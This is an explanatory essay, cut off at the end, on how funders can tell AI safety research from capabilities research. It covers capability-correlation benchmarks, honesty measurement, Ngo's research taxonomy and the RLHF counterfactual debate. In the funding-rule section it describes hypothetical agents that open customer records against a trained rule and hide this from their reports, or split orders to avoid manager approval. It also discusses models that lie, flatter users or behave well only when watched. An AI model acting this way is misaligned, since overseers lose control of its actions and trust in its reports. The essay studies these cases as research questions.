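On the facts test, only Q and R rank differently than they do on capability, each by one place. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the pressure test, the squared differences of 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9 add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. The facts test mostly tracks capability, and a developer could probably improve its score just by training a stronger model. The pressure test measures something that capability does not predict, at least among these five models.

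### What the correlations were

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, they report that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. Their capability benchmarks for chat models correlate with one another at 0.68 on average. Many safety benchmarks correlated with general capability at least that strongly.

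| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation for chat models |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less social stereotyping | 0.29 |
| RuLES Red Team | Keeps to rules when a user tries to get round them | 0.16 |
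| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed general capability. A strong negative correlation is expected for WMDP, because it is a knowledge test with the scale reversed, so a model that knows nothing about any subject looks very safe. The negative correlation for sycophancy is more informative, because a model could in principle know more without flattering its users more.

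Benchmarks with similar names can lead to opposite conclusions, as happens with calibration. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and always states 60% confidence, while another answers 90% correctly and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score also includes a term that depends on accuracy, p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. This gives the first model 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the second looks much better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across chat models, good Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure without the extra term.

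A funder could use this kind of result to compare two teams that both promise "better calibration". The measure each team chose would indicate which one might succeed just by using a stronger model.

Other results depend on how the team classified the benchmarks. In the version presented at NeurIPS, Ren and colleagues included GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, among the capability benchmarks. The revised version classifies it as a safety benchmark for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI on tasks that people do not fully understand, and treats its correlation of 0.78 as evidence that such research mostly measures capability. GPQA's creators hoped it would help oversight research by providing material for experiments on how experts can get truthful answers from an AI that knows more than they do. A model's raw score on the questions does not measure whether that supervision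 works. Ren and colleagues reply that current tests of oversight do not separate the model's ability from the success of the supervision. That is a fair criticism of the tests, but it does not show that every oversight project is capabilities research.

The revised paper recommends that new safety evaluations be published with their correlation with capabilities, that designers look for safety properties with low correlations, and that developers claim safety progress only when safety improves relative to capabilities. It also says that its results should replace intuitive arguments about which research is safety research, because those arguments were a poor guide to the correlations.

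### From a benchmark to a project

A funder usually has to judge a project, and a benchmark's correlation with capabilities does not measure a project's effect on them. Suppose a team adds ten points to every model's score on the facts test without changing the models' capabilities. The order of the models stays the same, so the correlation is still 0.9, yet the project meets even the strict version of Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard. Another team might improve results on the pressure test with a training method that also makes models better at everything else. That project would have a large externality even though the benchmark's correlation is 0.

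Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements are better suited to judging projects because they compare a system with and without the method. The correlation is more useful for choosing problems. If a safety property already improves as models get stronger, it will probably keep improving without a grant, and the money may do more good elsewhere.

Even for that purpose, the correlation partly reflects how companies have trained their models so far. A commenter called shash42 raised this objection on LessWrong in response to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the results by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024). More capable models tend to be newer, so their developers may also have used more safety techniques. In the worked example, suppose the developer of model T, the strongest, gives it extra honesty training and its score on the pressure test rises from 49 to 80. The squared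 differences now add up to 6, and the correlation rises from 0 to 0.7, even though the test is the same and T became more honest through the extra training rather than greater capability. The commenter added that researchers could artificially lower a correlation by choosing which models to include.

The co-author Adam Khoja, who posts as adamk, largely agreed. He replied that the correlations do not show an intrinsic or causal connection, that they depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, and that they may not persist in stronger models or in models with new safety techniques. He defended the correlations as a practical starting point for researchers and funders who want to know which safety problems will remain as AI improves. This is much more modest than the paper's claim that measurement should replace alignment theory in guiding safety research.

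The correlation between model size and benchmark performance can reverse, as it did on TruthfulQA. Larger models at first did worse because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, but even larger ones later did better. A funder would have concluded from the early results that the problem was getting worse with scale, and in 2024 that scale was solving it. According to the LessWrong post, it is reasonable to expect the same reversal for sycophancy.

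Safety research itself can cause such a change. On a test of whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks, the correlation with capabilities was −0.20 for base models and 0.40 for chat models. The conference version of *Safetywashing* recommends that safety methods aim to increase the correlation, so that later models become safer as they become more capable. It gives the example of using RLHF to reduce toxic language. A high correlation may therefore mean that earlier safety research succeeded, in which case a funder would be wrong to count it against that research.

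The two versions also differ on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour. The correlations are between 0.46 and 0.55 in the conference version and between −0.46 and −0.53 in the revised one. The sizes are similar, so the team probably changed which direction it counted as safer. But readers of the two versions would come to opposite conclusions about whether more capable models seek less power.

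Rank correlations also ignore the size of the differences between scores. If five models scored 60.1, 60.2, 60.3, 60.4 and 60.5 in order of capability, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though greater capability had barely raised the score. A project that raised the score to 80 would clearly have contributed something other than greater capability. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, suggested also looking at how much scores vary between models, and Khoja agreed that this was a more natural way to describe the problem.

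A safety method can also speed up AI development without changing any capability score. Suppose a company has a capable AI agent but cannot sell it because customers' rivals could trick it into revealing private data. A filter that blocks these attacks does not change the agent's reasoning, so the filter passes both of Hendrycks and Mazeika's measurements. But the filter also lets the company sell the agent and spend the income on building a stronger one.

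Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the related worry that safety research will create a false sense of security and lead to earlier releases. They reply that many companies plainly lacked credible safety efforts at the time, and that the field should watch for the problem in future. But the filter in this example works, so the company's confidence is justified and the earlier release still happens. They acknowledge a similar effect in their own x-risk sheet for a method of detecting hidden backdoors in neural networks, noting that reliable detection could increase militaries' trust in AI, and so the risk that they weaponize it.

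*Safetywashing* mentions the argument that self-driving cars are not widely used because they are not robust enough, so making them more robust would make them more capable. The paper lists this among "dubious" intuitive arguments and relies on correlations instead. Correlations can show whether robustness and capability scores rise together, but not whether a company would release a product once it became more robust.

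Finally, the method only works where there are benchmarks. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden backdoors because they lacked well-established ones. Interpretability, which falls largely under transparency, is among the kinds of research that funders find hardest to classify.

### Measurements since 2024

*Safetywashing* tested open models, none newer than 2024, that are far behind today's models. The paper's own check showed that GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, was already clearly ahead of them. The exact correlations are now mainly of historical interest, but other researchers have continued to measure how safety and capability are related.

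Some of the same researchers later followed their own advice and designed a test that capability does not dominate. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. The researchers gave each model a task with a reason to state something false, such as writing a misleading press statement, then asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it believed. They counted a model as inaccurate if its belief was wrong and as lying if it contradicted its own belief. Across 27 models, training compute correlated with accuracy at 0.87 and with honesty at −0.60.

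This is good evidence that "truthfulness" had been covering two different properties, accuracy and honesty, and that companies were improving accuracy, not honesty, by scaling. The negative figure for honesty needs more caution because the honesty score is the share of cases in which a model does not lie, which includes cases where it evades the question or has no consistent belief. Weak models may hold fewer consistent beliefs to contradict, which could make them look more honest than they are.

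In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) cast more doubt on the method. They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with two tests of knowledge. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model judged safe correlated with its score on one of the knowledge tests. The correlation was 0.85 across the first nine models, but fell to 0.16 when the sample grew to 20.

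A second apparent finding, a trade-off between two kinds of safety, also disappeared with more models. Among seven models, those that did better on this R-Judge measure tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. A funder should therefore give little weight to a correlation from a handful of models.

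The choice of score mattered as much as the choice of models. For the same 20 models' R-Judge results, the correlation with knowledge was 0.16 when the score counted only harmless records and 0.71 when it also counted unsafe ones. R-Judge's official score has a more basic flaw, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A low correlation with capability is useful only if the benchmark also measures safety properly.

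Wang and colleagues tested 18 models and found no statistical support for a single factor behind their results. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety depending on which company had made them. This is a problem for *Safetywashing* because half of its 26 chat models came from two families, Qwen and Llama, so its correlations may partly reflect those two developers' choices. Their finding does not overturn the high correlations for tests such as QuALITY, which are largely question-answering tests and would be expected to follow capability. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and describe their analysis as exploratory, so their own correlations may not hold in later tests either.

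Researchers also disagree about whether safety tests should be independent of capability at all. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, argue that such tests judge a system's potential for harm, which depends on its users and setting as well as on the model. On this view, GPT-5 may be less safe than GPT-2 because it can give useful help with designing a weapon. If so, removing the influence of capability from a test's score would hide part of the danger the test should detect.

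### Asking applicants for the number

In the funding calls compared earlier, no funder asks applicants to report a correlation with capabilities, although other funders may. NSF came closest with its exclusion but did not require any measurement.

The main obstacle is that applicants cannot measure the effect of a method they have not yet developed. They could report how strongly an existing benchmark they plan to use correlates with general capabilities, or promise to test those capabilities before and after applying their method. Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire is easier to use at this stage because applicants can answer it with reasons rather than results, though a reviewer then has to trust or check their answers.

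The requirement would be more practical for grants that pay for new benchmarks. A few benchmark designers, including those of RuLES, already reported such correlations before *Safetywashing* recommended it. The funder would have to choose the models, or at least agree on them in advance, because the grantee could otherwise pick models that produced a convenient result.

Ren and colleagues suggest that some researchers have an incentive to describe capabilities work as safety work because it appeals to grantmakers, but they give no figures for how often this happens. Requiring researchers to measure their work's effect on capabilities would make such mislabeling harder in the simplest cases, such as a proposal to improve "truthfulness" that would really improve accuracy. It would do little about a project whose side effect is faster software or an earlier product launch.

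A funder would also need to exempt tests meant to give warning. The LessWrong post distinguishes benchmarks that researchers try to improve on from "diagnostic" ones, which show whether AI has reached a certain level of ability, and says the analysis concerns the first kind. A working test of whether AI can carry out a cyberattack should track capability closely, so a high correlation is not a reason to reject it. Open Philanthropy's calls for tests of dangerous abilities were largely for diagnostic benchmarks like this.

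## Judging research by the problem it addresses

Applicants who cannot yet measure how a method will affect capabilities can still say which problem they want it to solve. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, argues in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that nobody can reliably sort research by its effects. Ngo proposes sorting it instead by the failures it studies and the kind of understanding it seeks.

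### Three arguments against sorting by effects

Ngo argues that the effects of research are hard to foresee because great research often links separate fields in ways that become clear only as the work goes on. Early physicists studied the motions of the stars and found laws that also applied to everything on earth. A breakthrough in understanding neural networks would probably have many uses too, and some safety research already does. Methods for supervising AI can catch misbehaviour and improve training data. Interpretability tools also let people draw more capable behaviour out of a model by adjusting its internal activity, a technique called steering. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied the theory of intelligent agents, kept that work secret partly because it might advance capabilities.

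Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more of today's research they consider useless or harmful. Ngo contrasts Eliezer Yudkowsky, who takes roughly the pessimistic view, with Paul Christiano, who has defended work on RLHF and on language-model agents. Two grantmakers could therefore expect a project to have the same effects and still disagree about funding it.

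Most machine-learning research improves performance in a narrow domain and is unlikely to generalise far, so it is neither alignment nor capabilities research as people worried about very powerful AI use those terms. Ngo calls it "applications research". An example would be a project to make a model better at reading invoices. A funder who only screens out capabilities externalities would let that project through, even though it does nothing for alignment.

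These are good reasons to distrust forecasts about single projects, but Ngo's alternative also involves a forecast. Ngo recommends certain traits because research that has them should, on the whole, do more to prevent misaligned AI. A funder who uses these traits is predicting the effects of a class of research. This is easier than predicting the effects of one project because a class has a track record, but the prediction will be wrong for some projects in the class.

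### Worst cases and inner workings

One of Ngo's two criteria is a focus on worst-case behaviour. Most machine-learning research tries to raise a model's average performance. A model that behaves well in 9,999 conversations out of 10,000 has an excellent average, but it may still be dangerous if it misbehaves in the one conversation where it predicts that nobody will notice. Ngo compares this with computer security. Ideally, ordinary software engineers would build security in from the start, but it takes different skills and rarely happens unless it is some team's main priority. AI developers are similarly under pressure to give up some worst-case performance for a better average.

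The other criterion is a scientific approach, which seeks to understand how things work rather than mainly to make them work, as engineers do. Ngo considers "science" too broad on its own, because a science of optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a network during training) would mostly produce better optimisers. The criterion therefore focuses on a model's cognition, favouring research on what happens inside the trained model over research on how it behaves.

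Ngo takes this distinction from psychology. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner held that scientists could study only patterns of behaviour, because mental states were out of reach. Cognitivists studied mental states as well, and psychology eventually combined the two approaches. Ngo thinks machine learning is where psychology was in the 1950s. This matters for alignment because behaviour alone does not reveal a model's motives. A model that is honest only under observation gives the same answers in a test as one that is always honest.

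Ngo combines the criteria in a three-by-three table. The columns run from average-case research on the left, through "pessimistic-case", to worst-case on the right. The rows run from engineering at the top, through the science of behaviour, to the science of cognition at the bottom. Scaling, or training larger models on more data, is in the top left corner because it is engineering aimed at average performance. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents, is at the bottom right. AI control, which guards against a model working against its developers, is in the worst-case column but the middle row, because it deals with what the model does, not why.

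Ngo defines capabilities research as work close to the top left corner of the table and alignment research as work close to the bottom right, with a spectrum in between. RLHF is in the top row and the middle column. A funder using the table would therefore put AI control closer to alignment than RLHF is, and RLHF closer than scaling is, without estimating how any of them affects capabilities.

### More axes

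A LessWrong reviewer of *Defining alignment research* agreed with the general direction of these answers but wanted to redefine both axes and add to them. The reviewer would replace "cognition or behaviour" with "mechanism or surface", because research on a model's internals can be shallow too. For example, a researcher might find that changing one internal setting raises performance without learning why.

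"Robust or fragile" would replace "worst-case or average-case", because it is often unclear which situations an average covers, and a rare failure can have a systematic cause. A fragile method is good enough if developers can tolerate failures and repair the system after each one, but they need a robust method if they cannot tolerate even one. This distinction is probably easier to apply to a proposal, because a reviewer can ask the applicant what happens after the first failure.

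The reviewer also prefers precise work to vague work but notes that precision is not enough. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training data, are precise but do not explain the mechanism behind that relationship.

The last addition is the human side. Alignment involves people as well as the AI, and people are often confused about what they want, so the reviewer would like a theory of agents that covers both. Ngo takes a related view in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can significantly improve technical alignment work. A funder who agrees would have to consider proposals outside a list of machine-learning topics.

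### A funding rule: competent violations

Open Philanthropy's guide to its research areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), applies a similar idea to projects on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment. These projects should study inputs that make a model competently pursue an undesirable goal, not inputs that merely make it hallucinate, misunderstand, slip up or get sidetracked. Misbehavior counts as competent if the model's actions serve some goal at several points in time or across variations of the situation. The foundation set this condition because it expected incompetent failures to go away as developers made their models more capable in general.

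It also stated a preference for work on agents, where a pattern of goal-directed action is easier to see. It favoured work on behaviour that developers had plainly tried to forbid, especially by training the rule into the model rather than only writing it in the prompt. It gave priority to accidental misbehaviour over misbehaviour that a user asks for.

Three invented proposals show how the rule works.

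A team proposes to study when an AI legal research assistant invents court cases. The assistant doesn't invent them to achieve a goal. It produces text that looks like a citation because it can't produce a real one. The proposal therefore fails the rule, however much trouble the invented cases cause in court.

A developer has trained a software agent never to open customer records without permission. The developer has seen the agent note this rule in its written reasoning, open the records anyway to finish a task sooner, and leave this out of its report. The agent does the same when the developer changes the task and the type of record. This proposal meets the condition and all the preferences.

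A team wants to know why a purchasing agent sometimes exceeds its budget. In some runs, it seems to have made a mistake adding up the prices. In others, it splits one large order into two, each just below the amount that needs a manager's approval. Splitting the order looks like a competent violation, but the agent may have copied a common office habit without intending to avoid approval.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that there was "no bright line" between competent and incompetent violations, but its definition suggests asking the third team whether the agent splits orders only when they would otherwise need approval, and whether it does so across different suppliers and prices. If so, the behaviour serves a purpose. If the agent also splits small orders for no reason, the behaviour is probably a habit. A funder could pay for a short first stage to test this, and fund the rest only if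 the splitting proves purposeful.

The borderline case also shows how the rule differs from Ngo's table. Both favour research on severe misbehaviour, but the funder's definition relies on patterns of behaviour, which a reviewer can check from records of the agent's actions. Ngo would want to know what the agent represented internally when it split the order. Behaviour across many variations is good evidence that the agent has a goal, but that goal might be avoiding oversight or just saving time.

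### Whether mistakes fade

The rule depends on the prediction that incompetent failures will fade. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide the most relevant evidence. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's "error-incoherence".

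On a question with four options, where A is correct, squared error (one of the measures the researchers tried) counts each wrong answer as 2, one for the missing A and one for the wrong choice. A model that picks B every time has an error of 2, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. Another model picks A in four runs out of ten, and B, C and D twice each. Its average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Its average answer is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the others, so bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The other 0.72 is variance, so its incoherence is 0.72/1.2 = 0.6.

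Hägele and colleagues measured leading models on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. Across all the tasks and models, incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Part of the reason is that harder questions take longer, but even on the same question, a model's errors were less consistent when it happened to reason longer than usual, although its accuracy was about the same.

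In the Qwen3 model family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as consistent as those of smaller models or less so, though this trend was noisy.

Rising incoherence can be compatible with Open Philanthropy's prediction, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while variance itself falls. Suppose a stronger model answers the same question with A eight times out of ten, and B and C once each. Its error is 0.4, of which 0.06 is bias² and 0.34 is variance. Incoherence has risen from 0.6 to 0.85, yet variance has fallen by more than half. The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and improved fastest on the hardest questions. So the prediction holds in the sense that models make fewer mistakes on a given task as they improve. It is weaker as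 a prediction about AI in use, because people give better models longer and harder tasks, where mistakes are still common and increasingly erratic. Hägele and colleagues expect failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Incoherence also differs somewhat from incompetence. A model that repeats a popular misconception every time is consistent but has no bad goal. Open Philanthropy would want to know about an agent that skilfully breaks a rule in half its runs, even though its behaviour is inconsistent. The experiments mostly used tasks with a clear right answer, where the researchers saw no real gap between what developers rewarded and what they wanted. The researchers worry that consistent errors will dominate as models improve where there is such a gap. They conclude that research on badly specified goals has become relatively more important,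 which is close to what the funder wanted to support. The models tested (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3) date from 2025, so the exact levels of incoherence may not hold for the much stronger models now in use.

A funder could keep the rule but make an exception for accidents in long tasks. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers, so ten answers leave about a tenth of it. The legal assistant's developer can repeat questions in this way or look up each case. An agent that has deleted a database cannot go back and average over ten attempts. Proposals about irreversible mistakes therefore have a better claim to safety funding than proposals about hallucinated citations, even though neither involves a forbidden goal.

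### Side effects on capabilities

Like NSF's exclusion, a rule that judges research by the problem it addresses does not limit a project's side effects. If the team studying customer records finds a way to train agents to keep to a rule throughout a long task, the same training may well help agents follow any instruction, which is a large part of what makes them useful at work.

The LessWrong reviewer accepts that research at the better end of most of these axes is also useful for capabilities. The reviewer argues that shallow or fragile research is still the worse choice overall, because it is often enough to advance capabilities but unlikely to be enough for alignment. That is a good reason to prefer one project to another, but it doesn't show that the better project is worth funding.

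The reviewer would once also have favoured work with no immediate application, because people building a dangerous machine should leave the parts that make it dangerous until last. By that reasoning, theory that does not yet help people build agents should come first. The reviewer now thinks the problem may be too urgent for this advice to apply.

Combining the two approaches would take little extra work in some cases. Open Philanthropy suggested that new tests for competent violations should ideally also measure any loss of general capabilities. It was worried about safety methods that make models worse, as adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave) often does. The same tests would also detect capability gains, and so measure part of the externality.

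### Who decides where a project belongs

Ngo concedes that each field's exact place in the table is "inherently subjective". Adversarial robustness, for example, aims to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Scientists have studied such inputs rigorously, but the best defences still seem to Ngo like improvised fixes, so the field is in the engineering row.

The annual survey Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety applied the table to about 70 research agendas. The editors sorted them by what the survey's *Methodology* (2025) calls their "best guess", so the labels depend heavily on the editors' judgment. *Inference-time* (2025), the entry on steering, classes that agenda as average-case engineering, which is where Ngo puts capabilities research, even though the survey covers safety work. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), another entry, classes its agenda as cognitive, although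 steering is one of its main tools. Both labels are defensible, because researchers on the first agenda want to change a model's outputs, while those on the second want to detect things like hidden goals. But a funder who accepts that explanation is sorting by the researchers' aims as much as by the problem.

A commenter on the previous year's edition, *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024* (2024), similarly complained that one agenda labeled worst-case was "definitely not worst-case, more like pessimistic-case". The 2025 editors describe the choice of column as a sign of an agenda's "implied optimism". People who expect alignment to be easy will see more value in average-case work, so the disagreement Ngo hoped to avoid returns when a funder decides how far to the right a project needs to be.

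The editors also grouped agendas by the problem they address, using a list by the researcher known as davidad. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, and six that address the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist shutdown or modification. A funder could use these counts to look for neglected problems. However, an agenda may be one person or a whole department, and the editors call their list "noncanonical".

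Ngo still considers the 2024 post underrated, but has become more critical of the field's vocabulary. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), Ngo lists "alignment research" and "scheming", a common name for an AI's covert pursuit of its own goals, among the concepts too vague or confused to support clear thinking about very powerful AI. Ngo also thinks Open Philanthropy and others, Ngo included, made a significant mistake by pushing safety researchers to engage with mainstream machine learning on its own terms. If Ngo is right, a funder with neat eligibility criteria might turn away the people with the most original ideas, because their problems do not yet have accepted names.

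A commenter replied that researchers already use "scheming" in a more nuanced way than Ngo suggests, and that they can use such concepts without first settling what "alignment" means. That seems right for a funder. A rule like "competent violations" does not have to be philosophically exact, but reviewers have to apply it in roughly the same way. A funder can check this by having two reviewers sort the same proposals separately and counting how often they disagree.

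## What would have happened anyway, and the dispute over RLHF

A funder who has found a good problem and a good plan must still consider the project's side effects on capabilities. These effects matter less if other people would soon have caused them anyway. A project's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. If a safety team publishes a training method in January and a company would have published the same method in March, the team's counterfactual effect is that the method came out two months earlier, however important it later becomes.

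Nobody can observe what would have happened without a project, so two people can agree on a technique's history and still disagree about its effect. The best-known such dispute in AI safety is over RLHF, which safety researchers developed and chatbot companies then adopted.

### From toy environments to ChatGPT

RLHF training needs ratings for more outputs than people can rate, so developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. They then train the main model to get high scores from the reward model. The simplest alternative is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which people write or select good answers and the model learns to produce similar ones. Much of the dispute is about how much developers could have achieved with imitation alone.

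Paul Christiano first wrote about the idea behind RLHF in 2015 and began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He thought the simplest plausible route to alignment was to have people judge an AI's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train the AI on those judgements. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and an AI might behave well until it could do damage too fast for anyone to react. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to objected instead that human judgements were too expensive. He worked on RLHF partly to remove that objection, so that people would take an interest in the harder problems.

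The early experiments taught agents simple behaviours in toy environments. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, built a larger team to apply the method to language models, and the team finished its first such project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and the team refined the method until it looked ready for products. Colleagues then used it on OpenAI's commercial models, under the name InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

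According to Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a history of how alignment researchers advanced capabilities, ChatGPT also inherited much of its code from WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. The head of the WebGPT project had presented it as alignment work too, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest.

### The alignment purpose and the experience gained

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch. He argued that it is hard to make progress on advanced alignment problems before solving the basic ones. If RLHF will eventually fail because clever models mislead the people rating them, researchers can learn more about that failure by building an RLHF system than by arguing about it. RLHF's components are also needed for more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a human judge.

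He also valued the practical experience. Safety researchers who have turned one theory into a working system will be better at doing it again, even with a very different theory. A community that avoided every problem whose solution might be useful would probably do little engineering, and so would struggle to put its own ideas into practice.

The best reply to both points is that the harder work mostly did not follow. Ngo argues that, to a first approximation, the promised next stage never came, and that Anthropic increasingly handed the judging to AI models instead of developing principled ways for people to check them. Christiano had conceded part of this in 2023, when he said that most of the follow-up work went poorly with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected ideas like debate to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they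 turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods better suited to small models.

In a comment on *What just happened?*, Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, defended working on RLHF before debate. He argued that if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debating helped or the model had simply benefited from human feedback. They needed a simple method like RLHF for comparison. This is a good reason for safety researchers to test RLHF, but a weaker one for them to make it ready for products.

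### A small share of progress, or $10 billion

Christiano also argued that people should expect safety research to cause only a small part of total progress in capabilities, because safety researchers are few, are not trying to speed things up, and work in a field where extra people bring diminishing returns. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He thought that would put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

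Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, has a good answer to the argument from numbers. Steiner put the ratio of AI workers to alignment researchers at about 1,000 to 1, but most of those workers work on other problems. A major machine-learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on making deep learning robust, and few of them were written with very powerful AI in mind. Steiner roughly guessed that an alignment researcher working on robustness has the equivalent of about ten competitors. Safety researchers choose topics they expect to matter for powerful AI, so their share of the progress toward it may be much larger than their share of the workforce.

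Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the most direct challenge in the comments on Christiano's defence. In his view, RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, and credited most of that to RLHF. He raised his estimate by half when the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months.

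Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought a version trained by imitating good conversations would have had a very similar effect. There is some evidence on this, none of it clean:

- Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF. Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, had imitated outputs that people rated highly. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better. But OpenAI may also have changed the underlying data, and the older model had already learned from human ratings, so some people would call its training RLHF too.
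- In early 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that became notorious for unhinged replies. Habryka, relying on an outside guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, took this as a sign that imitation could not produce a saleable chatbot. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.
- OpenAI reported that its raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model over 100 times larger. Ngo takes the larger model to be one trained by imitation. OpenAI's sentence mentions only GPT-3, and if it meant the original model, the result shows that fine-tuning helps a great deal but not that RLHF beats imitation.

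One commenter tried to reconcile some of this by suggesting that RLHF may improve a model's good answers only modestly but do much more to prevent bad ones, which are a company's main worry when deciding whether to release a chatbot. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, drew a similar conclusion from his own company's experience. "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot," he said in an interview that Ngo quotes. So Christiano was probably wrong that imitation would have done nearly as well at the time, but that does not make RLHF responsible for most of ChatGPT's success.

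Habryka and Christiano were closer on the size of the effect than the $10 billion suggested. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023, including spending inside companies like Google, at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and estimated that such an increase would bring very capable AI forward by one to two weeks. For the whole ChatGPT release, he guessed one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to 16, because he thought the new money would go more directly into building general AI and might intensify the race. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was inflated, in which case $10 billion would be a larger share. All these figures are guesses, and neither Habryka nor Christiano estimated the safety benefit in weeks.

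### Would others have done it?

Christiano also argued that RLHF was coming anyway, because developers had more reason to want it as models improved. He thought the team that built ChatGPT would have come up with RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka answered that the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up RLHF by then was Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI.

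Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, rejects the general form of the argument in its reply, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argues that markets find good ideas quickly only when many informed people compete to find them, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to reason in steps. A small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about the technique for a few years before it became widely known, and labs then began training models to do it. The example shows that a valuable idea can go unused for years, though not how long RLHF would have taken.

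Conjecture also warns that if every alignment researcher reasons this way, their small accelerations will add up. This seems to have happened with chatbots. Ngo points out that by 2022 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had each built a ChatGPT-like system, and that people motivated by alignment were deeply involved in all three. Each team could argue that others would do the work anyway, but those others were often safety researchers who could make the same argument.

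A funder should therefore ask an applicant to name the "others". Refusing the grant may change little if they are product teams at large companies. But if they are two more safety groups applying to the same funder, the funder can turn down all three groups, which may delay the work for years.

The argument also applies to benefits. A commenter told Christiano that his work on RLHF must have been roughly neutral if others would have developed it anyway. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that this is the main kind of effect anyone has in science. That is a good answer, but it also applies to the harm. An applicant cannot claim credit for bringing a safety benefit forward by a year while dismissing the capabilities gain because others would have produced it a year later.

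### A later, faster jump

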